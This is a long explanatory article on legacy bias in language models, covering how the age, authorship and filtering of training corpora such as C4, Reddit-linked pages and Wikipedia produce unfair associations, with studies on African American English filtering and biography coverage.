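# Legacy bias in pretrained language models: how old and unrepresentative training text carries unfairness into deployed systems

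## How a language model inherits the age and authorship of its training text

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of existing writing, called the training corpus. As the model learns to predict this writing, it also picks up the ways its authors wrote about other people. Many of those authors wrote years or decades ago, and some groups wrote far more of the text than others. Legacy bias is unfair treatment of a group, learned from unrepresentative or outdated text, that persists after the model is deployed.

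"Legacy bias" is not a settled term. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a typology of bias in AI systems, uses "historical bias" for distortions that systems take over from past injustice. *Biases in Large Language Models* (Navigli, Conia and Ross, 2023) uses "data selection bias" instead and treats the time of a text's creation as one sub-type. The best-known label, "value-lock", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) and covers only the part of the problem that comes from old text.

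The fairness literature distinguishes two kinds of resulting harm. Representational harm is the demeaning portrayal of a group, as when a model completes a sentence about a Black man with a word for a criminal. Allocational harm is unequal access to jobs, housing or services. A standard example of allocational harm is COMPAS, which is not a language model but a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Navigli and colleagues recount that it wrongly rated Black defendants as a higher risk for violent crime twice as often as white defendants. Maghool and Ceravolo link allocational harm to systems that make decisions and representational harm to systems that generate content. This distinction is hard to maintain for language models, since the same model can draft a news summary and rank job applications.

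### From word counts to associations

By learning to predict the next word, a language model turns word frequencies in its training text into associations. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 headlines that begin "Police shoot Black" and 1,000 that begin "Police shoot white". In the first set the next word is "suspect" 900 times and "man" 100 times. In the second it is "suspect" 600 times and "man" 400 times.

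During training the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure then compares that guess with the word that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. If the model gives "suspect" the probability p after "Police shoot Black", its average loss on those headlines is

L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

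which is smallest at p = 0.9. The same reasoning gives 0.6 for the second set. A well-trained model therefore ends up expecting "suspect" with a probability of about 0.9 after "Black" and 0.6 after "white", and that gap is an association between a group and a word. No headline writer had to claim anything about Black people in general for it to arise.

Real models store what they learn in adjustable numbers called parameters, not in a table of counts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and training changes them a little at a time. The model uses the same parameters in many different contexts, so what it learns from headlines can also shift its predictions for sentences that appear nowhere in the corpus.

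Suppose 800 of the 1,000 headlines about Black men are old, and 760 of those contain "suspect", while 140 of the 200 recent ones do. Editors today then choose "suspect" 70% of the time, but the model predicts it 90% of the time. More training on the same text would not help, because a model that matched current usage, with p = 0.7, would have an average loss of 0.44 on this corpus, against 0.33 at p = 0.9. Training would therefore push it back towards older usage.

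The prediction of 0.9 describes the corpus exactly, but whether it is biased depends on what it is compared with. Maghool and Ceravolo discuss a view of bias as deviation from a reference standard, which somebody has to choose. The example supports this view, because 0.9 looks wrong only to a reader whose standard is present-day usage or equal treatment of the two groups.

The way a product picks words also affects the bias in its output. A product that draws words in proportion to their probabilities will write "suspect" in nine out of ten headlines about Black men, while one that always picks the most likely word will write it in every headline about Black or white men. The second method removes the difference between the groups at this point in the headline, but it also removes the less common wording.

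### Pretraining, post-training, cut-off and deployment

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict words in the corpus. Post-training covers all the changes developers make to the model's parameters afterwards so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. It usually includes training on human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, developers use those judgments to train a second model to score answers, and the scores guide further changes to the first model.

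A developer who starts from a recent model can still add old language in post-training, because the data used there has its own authors and dates. Navigli and colleagues point out that researchers keep using old task-specific datasets because new ones require money and expert labour. SemCor, the usual training set for teaching a system which sense of a word a writer intended, is based on a collection of texts mostly from the 1960s. In it, the word "mouse" never means the computer device.

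The knowledge cut-off is the date after which a model has seen no training text. BERT, a widely used Google model, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia that predates COVID-19, and in its early months ChatGPT displayed a warning that its knowledge ended in September 2021. The cut-off gives the date of only the newest text in the corpus, though people tend to mistake it for the age of the model's knowledge. A model with a cut-off last spring may have learned mostly from pages ten or fifteen years older.

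After a developer deploys a model, its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. Many products can search the web for recent news, but a search adds text to the model's input without changing the associations the model learned in training.

### What the corpora contain, and what developers disclose

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists the sources of the model's training text. About 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Another 22% came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. These figures, which add up to 101% because of rounding, measure how often training drew on each source, not how large each source was.

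The Reddit share, 22% of the mixture, consists of pages that Reddit users recommended by linking to them, so these users selected the text more than they wrote it. They also helped determine what entered the mixture from Common Crawl, its largest part. As Bender and colleagues describe, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier that picked out documents similar to the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and a collection of books.

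Nobody outside the companies can draw up such a list for today's leading models. Two laws now require some disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data, including when they collected it and when they first used it, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published disclosures by the deadline, while xAI sued to overturn the law. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both give general descriptions and do not name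 datasets in detail.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger formal requirements. Since August 2025 it has required a public summary of training content on a standard template, and regulators have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset built from the completed summaries, shows that they give a size band for each type of data, the date collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about kinds of source. The template also asks which web domains the developer crawled, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider named the specific websites. The lab's companion list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Anthropic's Claude Opus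 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which the researchers could find no summary. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that developers of open-source models have been more forthcoming.

Even if complete, these disclosures would not show how much of a corpus is old, because they date text by when it was collected. A page written in 1998 and crawled in 2024 counts as 2024.

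### Who writes Reddit and Wikipedia

Bender and colleagues supported their argument about authorship with figures that many later writers have repeated: in a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, and women or girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. The Reddit figures are now badly out of date, though the Wikipedia figure has hardly changed.

In the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults and found that 27% of men and 23% of women ever use Reddit. Since there are about as many men as women, men now make up only a little over half of its adult US users. Younger adults are still more likely to use the site, with 40% of those under 30 doing so compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. But under-30s are only about a fifth of American adults, so they make up perhaps a third of Reddit's adult US users, about half their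 share in the 2016 figure. Gottfried and Park (2025) report in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* that 26% of adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, but caution that Pew changed its survey methods in between. The comparison with 2016 needs at least as much caution.

Reddit use now varies more by education than by sex. 36% of college graduates use the site, compared with 12% of people with a high-school education or less. Pew found that 26% of Black adults use Reddit, about the same share as white adults (25%), compared with 19% of Hispanic adults and 43% of Asian adults. But the survey counts anyone who ever uses the site, including people who only read and so leave nothing for a crawler to collect. It cannot show who posts the comments and links, or what variety of English they write in.

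The 2016 figures are a poor guide to Reddit now, but they may be the better guide to training text that Reddit users wrote and recommended around 2016, since that text does not change when the membership does.

Wikipedia's editors are a narrower group. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of editors worldwide identified as men and 14% as women in the 2024 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia. Among editors in the United States, 3% were Black, about a fifth of the Black share of the population (14.2%), and 3.2% were Hispanic, about a sixth of the Hispanic share (19.5%).

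Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined what the most active editors of 80 English Wikipedia articles, half of them on controversial topics, had made public about themselves. In 14.2% of 800 observations, the editor publicly identified as female. This is close to the survey's figure, but it leaves out women who did not state their gender. Of the observations that could be located, 67.9% were in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. The sample is small, and the most active editors of 80 articles may not represent Wikipedia's editors as a whole. The foundation sent out its next survey in April 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Community Insights 2026*.

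Only tests of a model can show how much the authorship of its training text affects its behaviour. A count showing that men wrote the text does not establish that the model favours men. Navigli and colleagues think it is important who wrote the text, but they say they know of little research on how authorship affects systems trained on the text.

### Authorship, filtering and date

Three causes can put an unfair association into a model, and the invented headlines can illustrate how they differ. As written, 900 of the 1,000 headlines about Black men contain the word "suspect".

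The first cause is who wrote the text. Suppose that one group of journalists wrote 150 of the 200 recent headlines and used "suspect" in 120 of them, while a second group wrote the other 50 and used it in 20. If each group had written 100 headlines and used the word at the same rate as before, the recent total would fall from 140 to 120. In practice, unequal access to computers is only one cause of such an imbalance. Bender and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which people who received death threats lost their accounts while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. They also describe older adults who discuss age discrimination on their own blogs, which a crawler is less likely to find because few other sites link to them.

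Filtering removes text that developers have already collected. Suppose a filter removes every page containing a word on a blocklist, and half of the recent headlines are lost because the articles beneath them quote a slur. Of the 900 headlines that remain, 830 (92%) contain "suspect". The model is not trained on the discarded pages, even though people wrote them recently.

Date is the third cause, and by far the strongest in this example. Balancing the two groups of journalists across the recent headlines lowers the overall share from 90% to 88%. Dropping the old headlines instead lowers it to 70%, and doing both lowers it to 60%. Other invented numbers would rank the causes differently, so each real case has to be checked for which cause is at work. Newer text doesn't help a group that the filter removes every year, and text from 1975 would still reflect its time even if its authors were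 perfectly balanced.

Published accounts often group the causes together. Navigli and colleagues classify both filtering and date as selection bias, which is reasonable because a developer chooses both. Bender and colleagues treat authorship and filtering as stages of a single narrowing process, in which each stage favours people who already hold the dominant view, and they make a separate argument about date.

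### The value-lock argument

That argument starts from social movements, which deliberately change language by coining terms, contesting old descriptions and drawing attention to perspectives that the dominant account leaves out. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so it cannot learn a framing that emerged after that text was written. Even if the text includes the new framing, it may be a small part of a huge corpus, and the model may learn it incompletely or not at all. Developers could retrain the model from scratch, but in 2021 Bender and colleagues judged the computing too expensive for even large corporations to do this often enough to keep pace. Institutions that build on such models therefore risk entrenching "older, less-inclusive understandings", in the paper's words.

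The paper's main example is how Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people, affected Wikipedia. It relies on a study by Twyman and colleagues, who found that as the movement grew, Wikipedia covered more shootings of Black people and its articles on them appeared sooner after the event. While writing about new cases, editors also created and updated articles on earlier shootings and incidents of police brutality, joining separate events into one story.

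A model that learned from a Wikipedia copy made before the movement lacks the later shootings. Because it also misses the later return to earlier cases, it has a different account of those cases, or none, even though they happened well before its cut-off. A user who checked only whether the model knew about events up to its cut-off date would not notice the difference.

The argument could fail even in this example, because Wikipedia changed within a few years and a model trained on a later copy would have taken in at least some of the new framing. The old framing stays locked in only if developers keep using old models or if old text far outweighs the new. Retraining on a current corpus deals with the first problem but may barely affect the second. Adding another 200 recent headlines to the invented 1,000, with the same 70% share of "suspect", lowers the overall figure only from 90% to 87%.

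The paper cautions that recent text can be unrepresentative too. Movements that attract little press coverage leave little text behind. News organisations also tend to overlook peaceful protest in favour of dramatic or violent events, which they nearly always cover critically. Even a corpus gathered today could therefore misrepresent a movement because of who wrote the text.

Bender and colleagues inferred how models would behave from Twyman's study of an encyclopedia. The inference is plausible given how prediction works, but they did not test it by training two models on earlier and later copies of Wikipedia and comparing what they wrote about police shootings. The premise about cost is the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on prices and company budgets in early 2021. Bender and colleagues also allowed that developers might avoid much of that cost by updating an existing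 model with a smaller amount of newer text, provided that somebody chose the text carefully and could test whether the model had learned the new framing or only the new words.

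## Whose English enters the training data

Before training a model, developers discard most of the text a web crawler collects, and their filters remove some varieties of English more often than others. The best evidence comes from C4, a corpus Google made from one Common Crawl snapshot and used to train its T5 models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published copies of C4 with and without its filters, so researchers can compare the text Google kept with the text it removed.

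Much of this research concerns African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans and some other people speak. An AAE speaker can say "He be driving" to mean that he drives regularly, or leave out "is", as in "He at home". These constructions follow grammatical rules, as do those of Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and media treat as the norm.

### From web page to C4

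Suppose a blogger writes a long review of a rap album, partly in AAE, and quotes a lyric containing a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves. Common Crawl copies the page in April 2019, the month of the snapshot behind C4. Google's filters delete every line that has fewer than three words or does not end with a full stop or similar mark, which removes the track list and photo captions. At least five sentences remain, the minimum for a page. A program called langdetect then estimates the probability that the page is in English, and the page is kept only if that probability is at least 0.99. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4, justifies this check by saying that most of the tasks it studied were in English.

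The review passes all these tests, but the blocklist removes it. C4 excludes every page that contains any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where dropping one suggestion does little harm. It includes slurs and obscenities but also the word "sex", so it can exclude a page of contraception advice as well as a pornographic one.

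Dodge and colleagues counted 1.1 billion English pages in the snapshot. The other cleaning rules reduced these to 395 million, and the blocklist removed a further 30 million, or 7.6%. Those 30 million pages held 21% of the text left by the other rules because they were long, averaging about 1,400 words and punctuation marks each, against about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, even if the rest is harmless.

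The language check can also wrongly exclude AAE. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half in language typical of Black neighbourhoods and half in language typical of white ones. A popular identifier classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence ("finna" means "about to"). On tweets of five words or fewer, Twitter's own identifier recognised 54% of the Black-aligned tweets as English and 74% of the white-aligned ones. On tweets of more than 15 words, every identifier recognised at least 95% of both groups. Since C4 keeps only pages with five sentences or more, the check probably removed little AAE. It may have removed more than these results suggest, because the study only measured whether an identifier labelled a tweet as English, while C4 keeps a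 page only if the identifier is nearly certain.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted what the owners wrote about their work and location, and ran ten filters on the sites, including the language detector langdetect. They found that language checks can remove English pages from outside the main English-speaking countries because the checks assume that each page is in a single language. Under one widely used set of rules, subject matter made a larger difference than region. The rules removed 47% of pages in a cluster about women's fashion and 19% in a cluster about law, while across regions the share removed ranged from 26% to 31%. The study did not look at race, which people seldom state on such pages.

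Geography also affects which text is available to filter. Servers in the United States host 51.3% of C4's pages. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosts 3.4% as many as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. Many website owners rent servers abroad, so these figures understate how much people in India and Nigeria wrote, but probably not by enough to account for the gap.

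### What the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist therefore removed much more than pornography, although some of the remaining 69% of pages may have been rightly removed because they contained abuse.

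Of the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or nonsexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships and marriage.

The largest differences were between dialects. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English (AAE) and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of White-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were White-aligned, 0.07% were AAE and 0.09% were Hispanic-aligned.

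These figures describe how people write, but a blocklist can also remove text because of the people it mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied C4's list to sentences from a 2024 crawl that named people with an entry in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3% and 1.6% for women and men of postcolonial origin, a category that includes African Americans. It therefore removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but it did not disproportionately remove mentions of people from the groups whose dialects it filtered more heavily. Wikidata covers mostly well-known people, so the result may not hold for text about anyone else.

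*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the 500 because automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters may do better on ordinary text.

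### A classifier built from tweets and census data

Nobody can check who wrote hundreds of millions of web pages, so Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, had built from tweets. Blodgett's team started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million US users posted in 2013. They looked up the racial make-up of the census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people, for each tweet's location and averaged these figures for each user.

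A statistical model then treated every tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each of four census groups: Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. It went through the tweets repeatedly, assigning each word to one of the vocabularies. The probability of assigning word w, in message m by user u, to vocabulary k is proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + απ_uk) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of vocabulary k. N_wk is the number of times the model currently assigns that word to k, N_k is the total number of words it assigns to k, V is the number of different words, and β is a constant that keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero. The second fraction combines the other words in the message with the makeup of the neighbourhood. Of the N_m other words, N_mk currently belong to k, and π_uk is group k's share of the population where the user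 tweets. Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the neighbourhood the same weight as ten words.

For a ten-word tweet from an area that is 60% Black, the second fraction is 6/19, or 0.32, if none of the other nine words belongs to the Black-aligned vocabulary, and 15/19, or 0.79, if all nine do. A tweet's wording can therefore outweigh its location, and the same user can write some tweets in AAE and others in SAE.

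The result agreed well with what linguists knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the others, and "talmbout" (talking about) was about 810 times as likely. The "be" in "He be driving" was 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. The Hispanic and Asian vocabularies were less successful, and the Asian one was full of foreign words of all kinds. Blodgett and colleagues left both out of their own analysis because they were unsure what the model had learned, so the 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable than the figure for AAE.

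Even for AAE, a classifier that learned from tweets may not suit web pages, which are longer and aren't linked to a census area. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native AAE speakers who had studied linguistics to read documents that the classifier had flagged in C4. Together they judged 1,054 texts.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to native speakers |
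|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers found AAE features in fewer than half of the documents in every row, and least often where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which probably explains the trend. A list of rappers can consist almost entirely of words that were typical of Black neighbourhoods on Twitter in 2013, whereas a person writing AAE also uses many words that everybody uses.

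Weighting the rows by their number of documents gives an overall rate of about 42%, which happens to match the blocklist's removal rate for AAE. The table does not cover most of the 280,604 documents that the classifier flagged. Those documents had a probability below 0.5 and were flagged because AAE was still the most likely of four categories. If the 42% rate held for them too, AAE's true share of C4 would be about 0.03%, not counting any AAE that the classifier missed.

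The classifier's errors also make the removal rate harder to interpret, since some of the "AAE" that the blocklist removed was spam or song lyrics. Lyrics, at least, do not explain most of the removal rate. Deas and colleagues found text overlapping with hip hop lyrics in nearly 15% of the flagged documents before the blocklist was applied and 12% afterwards. If those shares apply to all the flagged documents, the blocklist removed about half of the documents with lyrics and about a third of the rest, which is still far more than the 6.2% of White-aligned documents it removed.

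### AAE in other corpora

Deas and colleagues ran the same classifier on 12 open corpora, most of them newer than C4. AAE made up 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline, 0.03% in FineWeb, 0.08% in The Pile and 0.12% in both RefinedWeb and Dolma. The highest share, estimated from a sample, was 0.18% (±0.09 points) in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection that developers are supposed to filter further. The lowest was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value and served as the study's baseline. The classifier's false alarms affect all these figures, so the order of the corpora is more informative than the exact percentages. Developers of the leading commercial models do not release their corpora, which could have different shares of AAE.

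African American English (AAE) made up 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% afterward. Document counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed 37% of AAE documents, slightly less than the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported.

There is no agreed figure for AAE's fair share of the corpus, and how much of the shortage the blocklist caused depends on the figure chosen. Black people make up about 14% of the US population, but not all of them speak AAE, speakers often write in SAE, and the corpus also includes pages from other countries. Against a modest standard of 1%, AAE falls short by 0.89 percentage points before the blocklist and 0.93 points after it, so 96% of the shortage existed before the blocklist was applied. With any standard above 0.15%, more than half of the shortage existed beforehand.

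Dropping the blocklist would therefore recover only a small part of the missing AAE text. The rest could be absent because few people publish web pages in AAE or because C4's earlier rules removed them. The published shares don't show how much each cause contributes, because the comparison starts with text those rules had already filtered. RedPajama-v2 suggests that the scarcity of such pages matters more, since AAE makes up only 0.18% of it despite the light filtering. Like many dialects, AAE has been spoken for much longer than it has appeared in published writing, and transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online. Deas and colleagues also conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

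The AAE that does enter C4 is often a poor record of how people speak. The three native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and that 70% of those did not come from a human. The other 30% included companies' social media posts, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. The raters agreed fairly well on who was a native speaker, with a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

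The raters also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes about AAE or its speakers and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. Both rates were higher without the blocklist, so the list had some of its intended effect. But kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, so the raters agreed on stereotypes no better than chance. These agreement figures are based on only about 14 texts for each pair of raters. Three other speakers might well produce very different percentages. The finding that much of the text is inauthentic is better supported.

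### Quality filters

Besides removing offensive pages, many developers score pages for quality and favour those with high scores. OpenAI used a classifier to do this when choosing Common Crawl pages for GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages as examples of high quality, and the same amount of ordinary Common Crawl text as examples of low quality. The classifier learned a weight for each word and short phrase based on how well it distinguished the two sets. It scores a new page by adding up the weights and converting the total into a probability that the page belongs with the high-quality set.

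News organisations such as the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* are the most common sources in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, and 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents. Deas and colleagues found that only 0.03% of that copy is AAE. A page therefore scores well if it reads like professional news or an encyclopedia.

Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools to find out whose writing this favours. Student newspapers suited the test because they are the same kind of publication and have known locations. Articles from larger schools, or from richer, more urban and better educated areas, scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score rose by about one percentage point when local home values doubled, and by the same amount when the share of adults with a degree rose by 17 percentage points.

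The effects add up, though. Suppose one school has 250 students and is in a wholly rural area where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, while another has 2,000 students and is in a wholly urban area where 70% have degrees and homes cost $800,000. According to the study's regression, the second school's articles would score almost 15 points higher on average. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's topic could matter more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

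These preferences are hard to defend because the classifier's scores agreed poorly with other measures of quality. The classifier gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, and its scores for essays in an English exam were only weakly related to the examiners' marks. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Student newspapers provide little evidence about dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, predicts that filters that use Wikipedia as their standard will mainly preserve fairly formal, third-person text in Standard American English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, including language checks, toxicity filters and quality classifiers, on documents from RedPajama-v2, and found that 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to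 White-aligned English. Contrary to the overview's prediction, two of the three exceptions were classifiers with Wikipedia among their examples of good text.

A weakness in this test could account for both results. Its AAE sample consisted of documents to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and native speakers had found AAE features in less than a third of such documents in C4. The filters may partly have been reacting to keyword lists, which any quality filter should reject, and to pages full of musicians' names, which may look more like Wikipedia than AAE does. Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on genuine AAE conversations, lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations over the other two, but this test had no SAE conversations for comparison. Current filters therefore probably disadvantage AAE, but by how much is unknown.

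Filters may become less necessary as computing power grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. The researchers tested how well the models predicted text from C4 and two other curated corpora, so the discarded pages helped even with the kind of text that filters favor. But for the whole of Common Crawl up to 2023, they estimate that unfiltered text would give better results only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 700 times as many as it would take to train a trillion-parameter model on all of it once. Most developers will probably continue to filter heavily for some time, as in DCLM-Baseline, which keeps about 1% of the original crawl.

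Outsiders have few ways to check how filtering affects any particular group. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, describes the filtering only in general terms, as a mix of rules of thumb and classifiers.

### Whose words the models predict

A model trained mostly on certain people's writing should be better at predicting what those people would write. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* using fill-in-the-blank sentences. They used existing data from 307 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had each supplied the last word of about 1,000 sentences. For "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", half of them wrote "cry". One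 model's top prediction was "run", followed by "bark".

The participants had also given their age, gender, education and race. The researchers split them in two on each of these, dividing age at 38, which produced 16 groups. They tested 17 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their main measure, precision at 1, was the share of sentences for which the model's first choice was among the words a group gave most often. A second measure, mean reciprocal rank, also took rank into account.

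Every model fitted some groups better than others. The most accurate model, the larger version of RoBERTa, had a precision of 65.2% for its best-fitting group and 58.4% for its worst. The gap ranged from 3.6 percentage points in the largest GPT-2 to 10 in a small model called ELECTRA. When the researchers ranked the groups from 1 to 16 for each model, the best-fitting group averaged 3.1 and the worst-fitting 13.8, so the rankings were largely similar across models. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such research, summarises the result as showing that predictions were best for young white men and worst for young non-white men. The models also fitted older white participants poorly.

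Zhang and colleagues point out that the best-fitting group is also known for contributing the most to Wikipedia and social media. That is consistent with authorship as the cause, but the study cannot establish it, because it compared finished models without varying the text they learned from. There are other reasons for doubt:

- Only 47 participants were non-white, and they were spread over eight groups of between 2 and 11 people. In a group of three, the most frequent answers are whatever three people happened to write.
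- Some groups are harder to predict for anyone. When the researchers compared each participant's answers with the most popular answers overall, average agreement ranged from 58% in one group to 75% in another, a wider gap than any model showed.
- The people who collected the data had corrected typing errors and grammatical agreement, which may have erased some traces of dialect.
- Models of the same family learn from the same text, yet the gap changed with their size. It shrank from 4.9 to 3.6 points between the smallest and largest GPT-2, and grew from 4.9 to 6.7 between the two versions of RoBERTa. Something besides authorship must affect it.

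In *AI Predictions Biased Towards White Men Under 40*, a press text republished by Technology Networks, study co-author Anders Søgaard said that more data would not correct the distortion. He recommended changing the training algorithm to give more weight to data from a balanced population. This would help if unbalanced authorship is the main cause, but developers would first have to know who wrote their data.

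All 17 models are now old, and none had the training on human feedback that chatbots receive. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested two later systems, GPT-4o and Claude, by asking them to rate how offensive or polite texts were. Their ratings were closer to those of white annotators than Black annotators. The paper suggests that the training data may contain too little from some groups. But the pattern could also come from the people whose feedback shaped the two models after pretraining, and the ratings alone cannot show which was responsible.

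## What Wikipedia teaches a model, and how that changes between years

Wikipedia affects language models more than its small share of their training text suggests, since developers also use it as a standard for filtering other pages. Old copies of the whole encyclopedia remain available, so researchers can train models on Wikipedia from different years and compare the models.

### Who has a biography

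On 20 June 2026, 435,186 of the 2,135,812 biographies on the English Wikipedia (20.38%) were about women. The count comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who have been writing missing articles about women since 2015. The share was 15.53% in October 2014 and passed 20% in December 2024.

The share of Wikipedia biographies that are about women rises slowly because the old articles remain. About 28% of the biographies editors added in 2025 were about women, but with two million biographies already there, the overall share rose by only 0.26 percentage points. If half of all new biographies from 2026 onwards were about women, and editors kept adding them at the 2025 rate, the share would take about 16 years to reach 30%.

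Much of the remaining gap is due to sport. Andrew Gray, whose 2023 counts the project reproduces, sorted the biographies of living people by decade of birth. Athletes made up about 85% of the biographies of people born in the 1990s. Women made up 24.5% of that group, but 50.5% when athletes were excluded. Among people born in the 1930s, excluding athletes raised women's share only from 18.1% to 21.2%.

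In at least one profession, the gender gap in Wikipedia biographies has reversed. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar looked up 5,825 biology professors at leading US research universities. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have...* (2026), women were less likely than men to have a biography until 2018, but 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one by 2024. In *Women in blue?*, Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) point to Women in Red as a likely cause, since its members wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. The women with biographies had published less than the men and had shorter careers, so editors appear to have held them to a lower standard. The change shows that a fairly small group of authors can alter what Wikipedia covers within a few years, at least in a narrow field.

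### How the biographies describe people

Wikipedia can cover women as well as men and still write about them differently. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, searched six language editions for the people on three lists of notable people. The editions covered the women on the lists at least as well as the men, but articles about women discussed romantic relationships and family much more often. Articles about women also linked to articles about men more than articles about men linked to articles about women, even after adjusting for the larger number of articles about men. Since a link is usually on a person's name, the text a model trains on would more often mention a woman in connection with a man than the other way round.

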